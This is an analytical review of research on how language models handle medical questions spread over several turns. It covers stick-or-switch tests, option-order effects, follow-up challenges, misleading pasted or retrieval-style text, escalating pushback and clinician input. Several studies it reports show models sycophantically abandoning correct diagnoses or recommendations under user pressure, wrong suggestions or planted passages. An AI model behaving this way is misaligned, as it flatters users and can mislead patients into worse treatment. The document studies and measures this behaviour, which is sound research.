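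*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that tolerates more errors by comparing each pair several times. If each comparison is 95% accurate, taking the majority of three raises the accuracy to 99.3% and the chance of four wins in a row to 97%. Repeating comparisons helps only when the errors are random.

In a real conversation, a user who gets a wrong answer at the second turn can still ask at the end which of all the options is best, and the model might then return to the correct answer. C_T counts that conversation as a failure because it measures whether the model ever departed from the correct answer, but the user may care more about the last recommendation.

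### Qwen 3 and the coin-flip scores

The three larger Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all finished at about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two sets. A program that flips a coin at every turn would score almost exactly the same. It would keep the target through four choices with a probability of 0.5⁴ = 6.25% and through three with a probability of 0.5³ = 12.5%. Guo and colleagues describe the 32B model's scores as below random chance, which is true if chance means guessing once from the full list (20% or 25%).

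The number of options determines whether the match is genuine. Chen and colleagues state that the JAMA cases have four options, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives the same number for the MedMCQA questions. Four options mean three distractors and therefore three choices, so coin-flipping predicts 12.5% on both sets.

The number of options in MedQA questions is less clear. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each US question to leave four, yet one of the two sample questions in their paper has five. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) describes the test questions as having four or five choices, while *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used what it calls the official four-option test set. The 6% score on MedQA fits coin-flipping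 only if Guo and colleagues used questions with five options. With four, coin-flipping would score 12.5%.

If the match holds, sycophancy is a poor explanation. A model that adopts whatever the user suggests would end near 0%, and one that adopts suggestions only sometimes would not be expected to score one half at every turn, on three question sets and at three model sizes. These models also did better on isolated pairs than on full lists, so they could tell the options apart when the format was simple. A fault in the response format seems more likely. For example, a model might always answer with the same letter while the software shuffles which option has that letter, or the software might fail to find an answer in the reply and substitute a random one.

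The final scores don't prove that the model is flipping a coin at each turn. A model that got 95% of first pairs right and then kept the right answer about 40% of the time at each later turn would also end near 6% after four choices. The scores at each turn would show which happened. Coin-flipping would produce 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, while abandoning right answers would produce roughly 95%, 38%, 15% and 6%. If the first score is near 50%, the conversation can't be the cause, because the model has no earlier answer to abandon at the first turn. Reading a few dozen transcripts would probably settle the question faster.

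The 17 models lost a mean of 16.4 points, or about 279 points in total. If the three Qwen models lost 50 points each on MedQA, they account for more than half of that total, and the other fourteen lost about 9 points on average.

### How often models kept an abstention

The reported losses were about twice as large for abstention as for correct answers. On MedQA, Guo and colleagues report an average drop of 32.4 points in abstention, compared with 16.4 in correct answers. They report that GPT-5.2 lost 21 points in abstention and 0.8 in correct answers.

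These drops should be measured from how often a model chooses "none of the above" when it sees all the distractors together. But in the May 2026 version of the paper, the baseline column in the abstention table repeats the single-turn accuracies from the table on correct answers. The 32.4 points are therefore the difference between how often models find the correct answer when it is on the list and how often they keep abstaining when it isn't. Because these are different tasks, the difference doesn't measure how much a conversation lowers performance.

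The paper's text shows a sign of the same problem. One passage puts the single-turn abstention rates of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B near or below chance, and another puts them at 60% to 70%. The higher figures look like accuracy rates. Chance is 25% on JAMA questions, which have four choices (three distractors and "none of the above"). If Llama's abstention rate on JAMA questions starts near 25%, it can't fall by the 41.5 points the paper reports.

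Some of the result survives. Because both sets of losses start from the same baseline, subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the gap between the two final scores:

| Model and question set | Reported loss, correct answer | Reported loss, abstention | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models, MedQA | 16.4 | 32.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.2, MedQA | 0.8 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
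| GPT-5.2, JAMA cases | 2.3 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o, JAMA cases | 16.8 | 50.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, JAMA cases | 29.4 | 41.5 | 12.1 |

By the end of the conversation, models had kept a correct abstention much less often than a correct answer. A model is thus more likely to endorse a wrong diagnosis when a patient names only wrong ones than when the patient names the right one first. But the gap is weak evidence that the conversation caused the problem, since many models were also bad at abstaining in a single turn. The researchers could recompute the losses from the actual single-turn abstention rates, which the paper charts.

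Even with the right baseline, compounding errors would account for a larger share of the effect here. A model that rejects a lone distractor 80% of the time would reject four in a row about 41% of the time if its errors were independent. Model size also didn't reliably predict abstention. Llama 3.1 8B abstained more often than the 70B version on all three question sets, both with a single distractor and with the full list.

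### Switching to the correct answer

A model that never changes its mind would do very well at keeping an abstention, but it wouldn't help a patient who mentions the right diagnosis on the second try. The two-turn test therefore compares how often a model switches to correct suggestions with how often it switches to incorrect ones.

Guo and colleagues found that many models switched to both at nearly the same rate, up to about 50%, and they call this blind switching. Larger models were more likely to leave an abstention for an incorrect suggestion. (The paper labels some of the rates for the JAMA cases as MedQA, so readers who want a figure for one question set should check the table.)

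If a model accepts correct and incorrect suggestions at the same rate, its change of answer is no evidence that the suggestion is right. Suppose one in four of a patient's suggestions is correct. If the model accepts half of the correct suggestions and half of the incorrect ones, one in four of those it accepts is correct, the same share as among all the suggestions. A model that accepts 80% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the incorrect ones also changes its answer often, but 57% of the suggestions it accepts are correct, so the patient has some reason to trust the change.

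Blind switching fits sycophancy well, since a model that accepts whatever the user proposes would accept right and wrong suggestions alike. It also fits the format problem, because a model that picks between two answers at random would switch to correct and incorrect suggestions equally often, at a rate of 50%, the top of the reported range. For any model that scored at chance in the longer test, the equal rates are not separate evidence of sycophancy.

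The test also leaves out every question on which the model failed to abstain at the first turn. If one model abstains on 900 of 1,000 questions and another on 200, their switching rates are based on different sets of questions. The 200 might be the easiest questions, or those where the model preferred "none of the above" for no medical reason. This affects rankings of models by their rates much more than comparisons of the two rates within one model.

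### Other conversations and treatment choices

*ROUNDS* (2026), which tested seven models on five datasets, also found that models sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis after a misleading suggestion, even though they had received no new clinical evidence.

The evidence that models generally do worse in conversation is weaker. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compared diagnosis in an interactive conversation with diagnosis from a single message containing the full intake record, on 333 tasks. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, GPT-5.4-mini 8.7 points better and GPT-4o-mini 2.4 points better. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash from 64.2% to 18.0%. In conversation, the models had to gather the information themselves, so this comparison also tests how well they ask questions and doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the options. Still, the GPT results suggest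 that conversation doesn't always make diagnosis worse.

C_T must be adapted for a treatment choice like the one about apixaban, because there is no correct answer to keep. A researcher could count how often the model keeps its first recommendation as the user names the other options, then compare its last recommendations with those from sessions that named all three together. In the conversation from the illustration, the last message asks which of the three the model recommends, so the model can go back to restarting now even if it briefly preferred waiting. Stick-or-switch doesn't let the model return to an option it has dropped, so its losses probably overstate how often a user who asks that final question would end up with a different recommendation.

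## Which option is mentioned first

In the basic form of the stick-or-switch test, the correct answer is always in the first pair and is the model's current answer whenever a new distractor is introduced. This form therefore can't distinguish a preference for options mentioned early from a preference for options the model has already chosen. Both differ from a preference for the first item in a list.

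### Three kinds of order

In the anticoagulant case, an experimenter can change each kind of order separately:

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | "Should she restart apixaban now or in four weeks?" | "Should she restart apixaban in four weeks or now?" |
| Turn of introduction | The user asks about restarting now, reads the reply, then brings up waiting | The user asks about waiting, reads the reply, then brings up restarting now |
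| Current plan or challenger | "Now or in four weeks? Her doctor plans to restart now." | "Now or in four weeks? Her doctor plans to wait." |

When only the order of a list changes, the model still reads both options before it writes anything. If the options are introduced in separate turns, the model replies about the first before it learns of the second, and that reply becomes part of its input.

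An option's status as the current plan is strictly separate from its order, since the options in the last row appear in the same order both times. People usually mention the current plan first, so the two are easy to confuse. Status is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because a doctor who has examined the patient probably had reasons for the plan, and a model that leans towards it may be responding sensibly to evidence. An experimenter could remove that evidence by telling the model that the hospital's software filled in the plan by default.

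### Order effects in résumés and paint colours

The most detailed study of list position is from outside medicine. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) asked models to pick the strongest job candidate from a set of résumés, or the best paint colour for a child's room. They grouped the options into four tiers of quality and showed the models two or three options from the same tier at a time, in every possible order. Nine models chose colours, and three of them also chose between résumés.

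When both options were good, the models tended to pick the first. When both were poor, they tended to pick the second. The point at which the preference reversed depended on the model and the task:

| Model | Colour tiers where the first option had the advantage | Résumé tiers where the first option had the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
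| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

The pattern was less regular with three options. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the third tier. In the second tier, Llama 3 8B picked the first and last colours equally often and never the middle one.

The effects were large. GPT-4o-mini chose the résumé in the favoured position in 93.6% of comparisons between candidates of the same gender. But these results don't show how common order effects are, because the researchers deliberately selected options for which the model's choice changed with the order. This selection doesn't explain why the advantage moved from the first option to the second as quality fell, since a selected pair could have favoured either position. The colour results for two options come from only one pair per tier for each model.

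The researchers also tried letting the models declare a tie, and the position effects remained. So letting a model call two treatments equally good might not stop their order from affecting its answer.

### Tie-breaks and distorted preferences

A model that always picks the first option might have no preference and use the order to break a tie. Or it might prefer one option but still pick the other when the other is mentioned first. Yin and colleagues call the second case a distortion, and they call a preference that the order can reverse a "fragile preference."

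To tell a preference from indifference, they first ask the model to choose between the options in both orders at a temperature of 0. If it picks the same option both times, the preference is robust. If its choice depends on the order, they repeat the question many times at a temperature of 1, using each order equally often. An even split between the options overall suggests indifference, and an uneven one suggests a fragile preference.

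They illustrate this with made-up values, which can be applied to the apixaban case. Suppose the model gives restarting now a value of 5, and the option named first gains 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the option with the higher total. At a temperature of 1, the first option's total also changes by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. The last row below extends their example to a stronger preference.

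| Value of waiting | Choice at temperature 0 | Waiting chosen at temperature 1, named first | Waiting chosen at temperature 1, named second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (equal) | Whichever is first | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 5.1 (slightly better) | Whichever is first | 87.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5.3 (clearly better) | Waiting | 100% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

The first two rows look identical at a temperature of 0. Only the repeated answers at the higher temperature show that the model in the second row leans toward waiting.

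Across three models and four tiers, eight of the twelve colour pairs showed a statistically significant preference that the order of the options had hidden. The other four pairs may have preferences too small to detect. With 100 answers per pair at each temperature, as the researchers describe, a split has to reach about 61 to 39 to be significant.

This method needs no answer key, so researchers could apply it directly to treatment choices. It assumes that the share of answers at a temperature of 1 reflects the model's preference. This assumption is less certain for models that write out their reasoning first, because a higher temperature changes the reasoning as well as the final choice.

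The quality pattern is harder to apply to medicine. The options for the woman with the ulcer might all count as good, because each is defensible, or all as poor, because each carries a risk of a stroke or another bleed. The study therefore can't be used to predict which treatment would gain from being named first. It also presented all its options in one message, so its results don't show whether the turn in which an option is introduced matters.

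### Reordered options in medical questions

The closest medical test uses exam questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave 4,183 MedMCQA questions to MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, at a temperature of 0. They then reordered the options in four ways:

| Order of the options | Accuracy | Questions where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | – |
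| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moved by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moved by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only the distractors swapped | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The average of the last column, 59.1%, is the study's main result, but it should probably be treated with caution. The original order is only one possible order, so it is strange that accuracy falls by 20 points or more whenever the correct answer moves. The model picks A too often, and A is correct in 32% of the original questions, but this could explain only a few points of the drop. In a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, the same researchers tried four orders per question and found an average accuracy of 45.1%, with little difference between orders.

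One possible cause is a scoring error. If the software did not update the answer key when the options moved, a model that always chose the same answer text, wherever it was listed, would appear to score about 17% when every option moved, 25% after a random shuffle and 47.6% when only the distractors moved. Those figures are close to the reported ones. However, a worked example in the paper uses the updated key, so someone would have to check the code to be sure.

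The test with four orders seems more reliable. In that test, changing the order barely affected average accuracy, but it did change the answers to individual questions. Average agreement across orders was 70%. A new order corrects some wrong answers and makes some right answers wrong, so a benchmark score can stay the same even when many patients would get different answers.

The order of options seems to affect stronger models much less, although the evidence comes from a law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers from leading models such as GPT-5, and 25% to 30% of answers from small ones. Some of these answers may have changed between runs even without shuffling.

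Option order could still affect a strong model even if its exam results don't show it. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the model is unsure on too few questions. The paper also cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order matters most when a model is undecided between its top two or three choices. A model seems likely to be undecided in this way about a treatment decision that divides doctors. Two of the models that Landon and colleagues asked about restarting an anticoagulant were close to evenly split, and we could not infer from consistent exam answers how reordering the options would affect their recommendations on that question.

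Exam results could also overstate the effect. Earlier work cited in *Bits or permutations?* identifies the option letters as one of the main causes of position bias. A patient who writes "restart now or wait four weeks" doesn't label the options with letters, so that part of the effect may disappear.

There seems to be no published medical experiment that changes only the order in which the user introduces the options across turns, though one may exist. Guo and colleagues introduce the options one by one, but they don't compare cases where the correct answer comes first with cases where it comes last. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) spreads the clinical facts over several turns rather than the treatment options.

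The direction of such an effect is hard to guess. The option the user names first would have an advantage if the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier advice, but the last option would have one if the model treats each new option as a hint about what the user wants. In the anticoagulant conversation, the two tendencies could cancel out on average and still change the recommendation for individual users.

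### How doctors respond to sets of options

Doctors' choices also depend on how the options are presented. In a well-known 1995 experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir varied the number of alternatives to the current plan for a patient with hip osteoarthritis, which was to refer him to a surgeon without trying another drug. When doctors could add one new painkiller to the referral, 47% did, but only 28% added one when they had two to choose from.

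The result is surprising because a new option should only draw choices away from the existing ones, yet the share of doctors who kept the original plan rose from 53% to 72%. Redelmeier and Shafir proposed that the extra option made the decision harder, so more doctors stayed with the plan they already had.

A larger trial, reported in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It randomly assigned 402 US doctors to see either one alternative or several. It used an updated version of the hip case and a second case in which a patient with back pain asks for more opioids.

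| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Careless answers could explain part of the rise, because a doctor who picked at random would leave the current plan half the time with one alternative and two thirds of the time with two. But random picking would also make the rate climb with every further alternative, and in the back pain case it stayed between 55% and 59% whether doctors saw two, three or four. The researchers also excluded people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks.

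The newer trial is the better evidence, but neither experiment varied the order of the alternatives. Both concern the current plan and the number of alternatives to it. They also give a reason to test separately whether mentioning the appendage device changes how a chat model chooses between restarting now and waiting, even if it never recommends the device.

People's choices can depend on order too. In *Better than expected* (Rigoli and Dolan, 2018), 41 adults chose between a sure payment and a gamble, shown one after the other. They picked the first option half the time overall, but about 52% of the time when the amount on offer was better than expected and about 48% when it was worse. Yin and colleagues describe their quality pattern as undocumented in humans, but this result looks like a much weaker version of it, at least for small sums of money.

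In real consultations, doctors often name treatments one after another. *Generating the perception of choice* (Toerien, Reuber and colleagues, 2018) analyses recordings from neurology clinics in Glasgow and Sheffield. In one, a neurologist tells a man with epilepsy that there are several possibilities, describes three drugs, starting with the oldest, and asks what he thinks. The patient rules out the second because of its side effects, is drawn to the third but hesitates because it is new, and settles on the first.

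The neurologist makes clear at the start that there is more than one option. Land, Parry and Seymour (2017), in *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters*, suggest that doctors do this because patients might otherwise think the first option is the only one. A chat user who asks "Do you recommend restarting now?" gives no such warning, so the model may give an answer that it would have withheld if the user had said that two more options were coming.

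A speaker can also use a list to recommend one of the options. Land and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who announces three choices, dismisses two and then presents the third. If a user lists treatments in a similar way, a model that favours the last one may be responding to what the user seems to want. These recordings don't isolate the effect of order, because nobody repeated a consultation with the options reversed.

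*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), an early comparison of models and doctors, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 on clinical cases involving ten cognitive biases. It found that the models' biases could be larger than those of practising clinicians. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as evidence that being a machine doesn't make a model immune to human-like biases.

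### When an order effect harms the patient

The harm from a change in order depends on how often it changes the recommendation and how much worse the other treatment is. Suppose reversing the order of two treatments moves 30% of recommendations from the better one to the worse one, and patients follow the advice. If the worse treatment causes one extra serious complication per 1,000 patients, the reversal causes 0.3 extra complications per 1,000. The reversal causes 15 per 1,000 if the worse treatment causes 50.

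When two treatments are nearly equal, their order has little effect on patients' health, but it can still push patients towards a treatment that suits them less, such as a procedure they would rather avoid. The effect can also add up. If a hospital's software always lists the same drug first, it could shift prescribing across thousands of patients without anyone having decided it.

When one treatment is clearly better, switching away from it is an error. One of Sadanandan and Behzadan's exam questions is about which drug treats an acute attack of gout. The options include colchicine, which is correct, and allopurinol, which is for long-term prevention. A model that recommended allopurinol because the user mentioned it first could leave the patient in pain for longer.

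Yin and colleagues regard tie-breaks as relatively benign and distortions as the real problem. That makes sense for résumés and colours, where they judge the model's choices only against its own preferences. In medicine, a model can be indifferent between two treatments because it has failed to account for the fact that separates them, such as the patient's poor kidney function. Breaking the tie by position would then give some patients the worse treatment, even though the order didn't override any preference. Conversely, an order that reversed a fragile preference would do no medical harm if the preferred treatment was no better than the alternative.

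If a user reverses the order of the options and gets a different answer, the model's preference is weak or absent. This doesn't show that the treatments are equally good. Judging that takes clinical evidence or a doctor who knows the case.

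## Follow-up questions that challenge the answer or add context

In the stick-or-switch test, the user brings up new options without arguing for them. Real users often go further by asking the model to check its answer, telling it that someone disagrees, or pasting in something they have read. The effects of these messages vary widely, and the largest measured losses of accuracy come from pasted text.

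### Three kinds of follow-up

Suppose a model has recommended restarting apixaban now for the woman with the stomach ulcer. The user could reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of follow-up | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | "Please check your reasoning, then give me your final recommendation." | Nothing |
| Stated disagreement | "A senior doctor on the ward thinks she should wait four weeks." | Another person's opinion |
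| New text | "I found this: 'A healing ulcer can bleed again if the patient restarts an anticoagulant early.' Does this change your answer?" | A general claim about the treatment |

None of these messages contains a new fact about the patient. The neutral request gives a model the least reason to switch to recommending waiting. It is hardest to tell whether the switch is justified after the pasted text, because a true statement about a treatment can be a good reason to change a recommendation.

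Someone who disagrees can dispute whether an answer is correct, what it is based on, or whether the other party has any right to give advice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 study of responses to user disagreement, takes this distinction from research on human conversation. "That's wrong," "What is that based on?" and "You're not a doctor" therefore call for different replies, and only the first directly asserts that the recommendation should change.

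### What each kind does to exam answers

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested all three kinds with MedQA-Followup, built on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. The model first answers an ordinary exam question, reasoning step by step. The user then sends one follow-up, and the model answers again with the whole conversation in its input. The researchers set the temperature to 0.

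The researchers used five wordings for the neutral request. Another five suggested a randomly chosen wrong option and attributed it to a source such as a senior clinician, several colleagues or an answer checker. For the follow-ups that added new text, they had GPT-4.1 write passages of four to ten sentences. Some passages supported the most plausible wrong option, and the user presented these either as extra context or as information they had found. Presenting a passage as found information imitates retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the conversation. Other passages supported a diagnosis that wasn't among the options, or listed information missing from the case.

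| Accuracy after the follow-up | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 91.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 84.7% | 64.2% |
| Neutral request (average) | 84.6% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 84.4% | 64.1% |
| Wrong suggestion (average) | 48.6% | 89.5% | 87.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| New text (average) | 45.6% | 61.7% | 50.1% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Retrieval-style text only | 13.5% | 47.8% | 32.5% | 27.6% | 24.4% |

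After neutral requests, GPT-4.1 lost only 0.5% of its original accuracy, or about six questions. As with reordered options, more individual answers may have changed than the average shows. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 7.2%, mostly because of two wordings. Its accuracy fell by 10.7% when the user asked it to reread the question and verify its reasoning, and by 23.7% when the user asked it to identify and remove assumptions that went beyond the question. Diagnosis usually requires some assumptions, so the second wording may have led Claude to drop sound inferences. GPT-4.1 lost only 0.7% with the same wording.

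The developer's standing instructions also affected the results. In the main experiment, they told the GPT and Claude models to watch for blind spots they might share with the doctors they support. Without that text, Claude's average loss from neutral requests fell from 7.2% to 2.5%. The warning might make a model quicker to doubt a correct answer, but it also helped Claude resist the senior clinician's wrong suggestion. Claude's accuracy after that suggestion was 54.0% with the warning and 31.0% without it.

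Wrong suggestions reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 3.2% and Claude's by 46.7%. Some deference to a senior clinician is reasonable. By the Bayesian test, a model that is right 91% of the time should adopt the clinician's answer if the clinician is right more often, assuming that both spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But this can't explain why Claude's accuracy fell by 62.7% when the user mentioned only that a similar-looking question earlier that day had a different answer, which is hardly any evidence about the current question.

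The effect of a source was also hard to predict from one model to the next. MedGemma 27B lost 52.6% when told what an answer checker expected and 11.0% when told what a senior clinician believed. MedGemma 4B lost far more when told the clinician's belief than when told the checker's expectation.

Retrieval-style text lowered Claude's accuracy the most, from 91.2% to 13.5%. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing because the text moved most of Claude's answers to a particular wrong option. When the user presented the same kind of passage as additional context and asked whether it changed the answer, Claude scored 29.9%, so about 16 points of the drop seem to depend on how the user introduced the passage. The introduction made almost no difference to GPT-4.1.

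Most of these questions test diagnosis or medical knowledge. Questions from Steps 2 and 3 of the licensing exam, which cover clinical decisions and patient care, were more vulnerable than the basic science questions from Step 1. With new text, Claude lost 55.1% of its accuracy on the clinical questions and 45.6% on the science questions. Accuracy fell most on questions about ethics, communication and patient safety, and least on statistics questions. This suggests that recommendations based on judgement are easier to change than answers that a model can calculate, though exam questions about ethics are only a rough stand-in for treatment decisions.

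On the project's web page, Manczak and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 25.5% with retrieval-style text. That is somewhat better than its predecessor's 13.5%, but the page describes a filtered set of 1,050 questions, so the two figures probably aren't directly comparable.

### Several follow-ups in a row

A dissatisfied user may send several challenges. Manczak and colleagues combined two or three follow-ups in one conversation and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop they would expect if the effects added up. Their estimate counted a question as wrong if any of the follow-ups had produced a wrong answer on its own. In 85% of combinations, the actual drop was smaller than the estimate.

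This offers limited reassurance. If retrieval-style text alone makes Claude wrong on 86.5% of questions, the expected loss from combining it with anything else is at least that large, and the actual loss can't exceed it by much. A combination can also do less harm than the two follow-ups' separate effects added together and still do more than either alone. According to the project page, Claude's accuracy fell further, to 8.7%, after two or more follow-ups, while a Gemini model partly recovered.

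A model could plausibly recover the right answer when the messages conflict. If a senior clinician favours one wrong option and the pasted text supports another, their disagreement is a reason to doubt both. A user who keeps pressing for the same option creates no such disagreement.

### Could the new text justify the switch?

Manczak and colleagues describe the follow-up passages that support a wrong option as medically accurate, clinically plausible and compatible with the correct answer. If so, some of the switches that produced the fall to 13.5% might be warranted revisions rather than failures.

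The keyed answer still counts as correct because the patient in the question is the same. The question writer chose that answer using general medical knowledge, which includes accurate statements about diseases and drugs, so adding such a statement can't make the answer wrong unless the key was already mistaken. A new fact about the patient could make the answer wrong, but it would also change the question, and the old key would no longer be a fair standard.

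An accurate passage can still give a model new information, so a model that guessed the right answer might reasonably switch to another option after reading a good argument for it. This seems unlikely to explain most of the loss of accuracy in models that had just answered over 90% of the questions correctly and written out their reasoning.

It is also doubtful that all the passages were accurate. The instructions asked GPT-4.1 for factual information that would make the wrong option seem more relevant to the case. They didn't tell it to avoid contradicting the correct answer, and the paper reports no check by clinicians.

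In one published example, a man with bladder cancer loses some of his hearing after chemotherapy, and the model must identify how the drug caused this. The correct answer is DNA cross-linking, which is how cisplatin works. A follow-up passage instead attributes hearing damage to free radicals from another drug, doxorubicin. GPT-4.1 kept the correct answer when the passage was one or ten sentences long but switched when it was twenty, saying it provided comprehensive evidence. Doxorubicin is known mainly for damaging the heart, so the longer passage gave the model no better reason to switch.

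Even a fully accurate passage is weak evidence if someone wrote it to support an option chosen in advance. GPT-4.1 could probably have written a plausible passage for many of the other wrong options. The models weren't told how the passages had been made, but the same problem arises when a patient searches the web for reasons to wait. Finding some doesn't show that waiting is better for that patient.

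The passages that list missing information are a clearer test. The missing test results are already apparent from the case, so listing them gives a model no reason to prefer another option. Yet these passages reduced Claude's accuracy from 91.2% to 65.7% and GPT-4.1's from 92.5% to 72.4%. Some replies may have refused to pick any option, which would be more defensible. Otherwise, losses of 20 to 25 points are hard to justify medically. MedGemma 27B lost only about one point, so the task doesn't force models to switch answers.

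Nobody seems to have measured how much of the larger loss is warranted. Clinicians could answer the same questions with and without the passages, and their rate of switching would serve as a benchmark. If they kept the keyed answer almost every time, nearly all of the models' switches would be errors.

Does it matter that the misleading text arrives in a follow-up, or only what the text says? The paper contrasts large losses after follow-ups with small losses when misleading material appears in the first message, but the two sets of material differ. The first messages used hints and altered answer options from earlier studies, while the follow-ups used newly written suggestions and passages. The test from the ibuprofen example would separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. If Claude also scored 13.5% with the same passage in the opening message, it would be vulnerable to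 misleading text whenever that text arrived.

In the apixaban case, an experimenter could paste a passage about ulcer healing into some sessions and one about stroke risk into others, both accurate and equally long. A well-informed model should already account for both points. If it recommends waiting after the first passage and restarting after the second, its recommendation depends mostly on which passage the user happened to find.

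### Disagreement that escalates

Kim and colleagues studied users who keep objecting. After the model's first answer, the user expresses mild confusion, then repeats the objection or brings up a related misconception, then offers a personal counterexample, and finally questions the AI's credibility. The researchers tested ten models on 897 case reports that require a diagnosis and on 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Neither task involves choosing a treatment for a patient.

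Their main measure, resistance, is the share of conversations in which the model hasn't yet abandoned its first answer:

R(t) = conversations with no change up to pushback t / all conversations

They also report the turn of flip, which is the number of the first pushback after which the model changes its answer. A model that never changes gets a 5. The average turn of flip follows directly from resistance:

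average turn of flip = 1 + R(1) + R(2) + R(3) + R(4)

Two models can therefore have the same average even if one gives way immediately in some conversations and never in others, while the other gives way gradually. The four resistance figures reveal the difference:

| Model | Diagnosis, after 1 pushback | Diagnosis, after 4 | Research questions, after 1 | Research questions, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
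| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 83.5% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 48.8% | 55.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 53.9% | 14.3% |

The Claude models changed most of their diagnoses after the mildest objection. The Gemini models' largest drop in diagnosis came after the personal counterexample. Kim and colleagues conclude that all models change their answers more easily on questions with a few fixed options than on open diagnoses. That holds for the Gemini and OpenAI models, but Haiku 4.5 changed its answers more easily on open diagnoses, and Sonnet 4.5 finished at about the same level on both.

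Resistance, like the stick-or-switch score, does not count cases where a model switches away from its first answer and later returns to it, so R(4) can understate how many users end up with that answer.

The absolute figures also depend on the judge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the objections and judged whether each reply contradicted the original diagnosis. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for 500 of the cases, every model appeared more resistant, but the three companies ranked in the same order. The Claude models also had a 300-token reply limit and no extended reasoning, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

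The experiment had no comparison group with a neutral follow-up, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. Kim and colleagues count every change as sycophancy. This could overstate sycophancy, especially for Claude, because Claude Sonnet 4 changed many answers in MedQA-Followup when the user merely asked it to recheck its assumptions.

### Are correct answers easier to dislodge?

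A tendency to change answers would do less harm if models mostly abandoned their mistakes. On the research questions, Kim and colleagues found the reverse for most models. After four pushbacks, GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. They summarise this with the sticky incorrect ratio:

SIR = share of incorrect answers kept / share of correct answers kept

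GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its incorrect answers and 11.6% of its correct ones, a ratio of about 2.7. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio among the OpenAI models, at 5.1, while Gemini models ranged from about 1.1 to 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.7, so it was more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one.

Kim and colleagues interpret high ratios as misplaced confidence, but they could also result from how often a model answers "maybe". They observed that OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. That answer is easy to defend against any objection. If it is also usually incorrect, a model that chooses it often will keep many incorrect answers, even without a general tendency to stick with incorrect answers. Calculating the ratio separately for yes, no and maybe would show whether this is the cause.

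Abandoning a mistake doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model that were initially right switched to a wrong answer after an objection in 41.8% and 43.1% of conversations. When they were initially wrong, the same objections led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, an objection lowers a model's average accuracy if it was initially right more than about a quarter of the time. Both models are small, and the leading chatbots may behave differently.

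### Expert and misleading advice from doctors

A model that never changes its answer can't benefit from a doctor's correct advice, so *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested both good and bad advice. The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, such as GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Each configuration answered each case 20 times per condition.

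In the first experiment, the models received a case either alone or with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The developer's instructions were to analyse the case independently. Expert lists contained the correct diagnosis, while misleading lists omitted it and recommended unsuitable next steps. On average, expert lists made the models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, and misleading lists made them 5.4 points less likely. The gain from expert lists is hard to interpret because a model could achieve it by copying the list.

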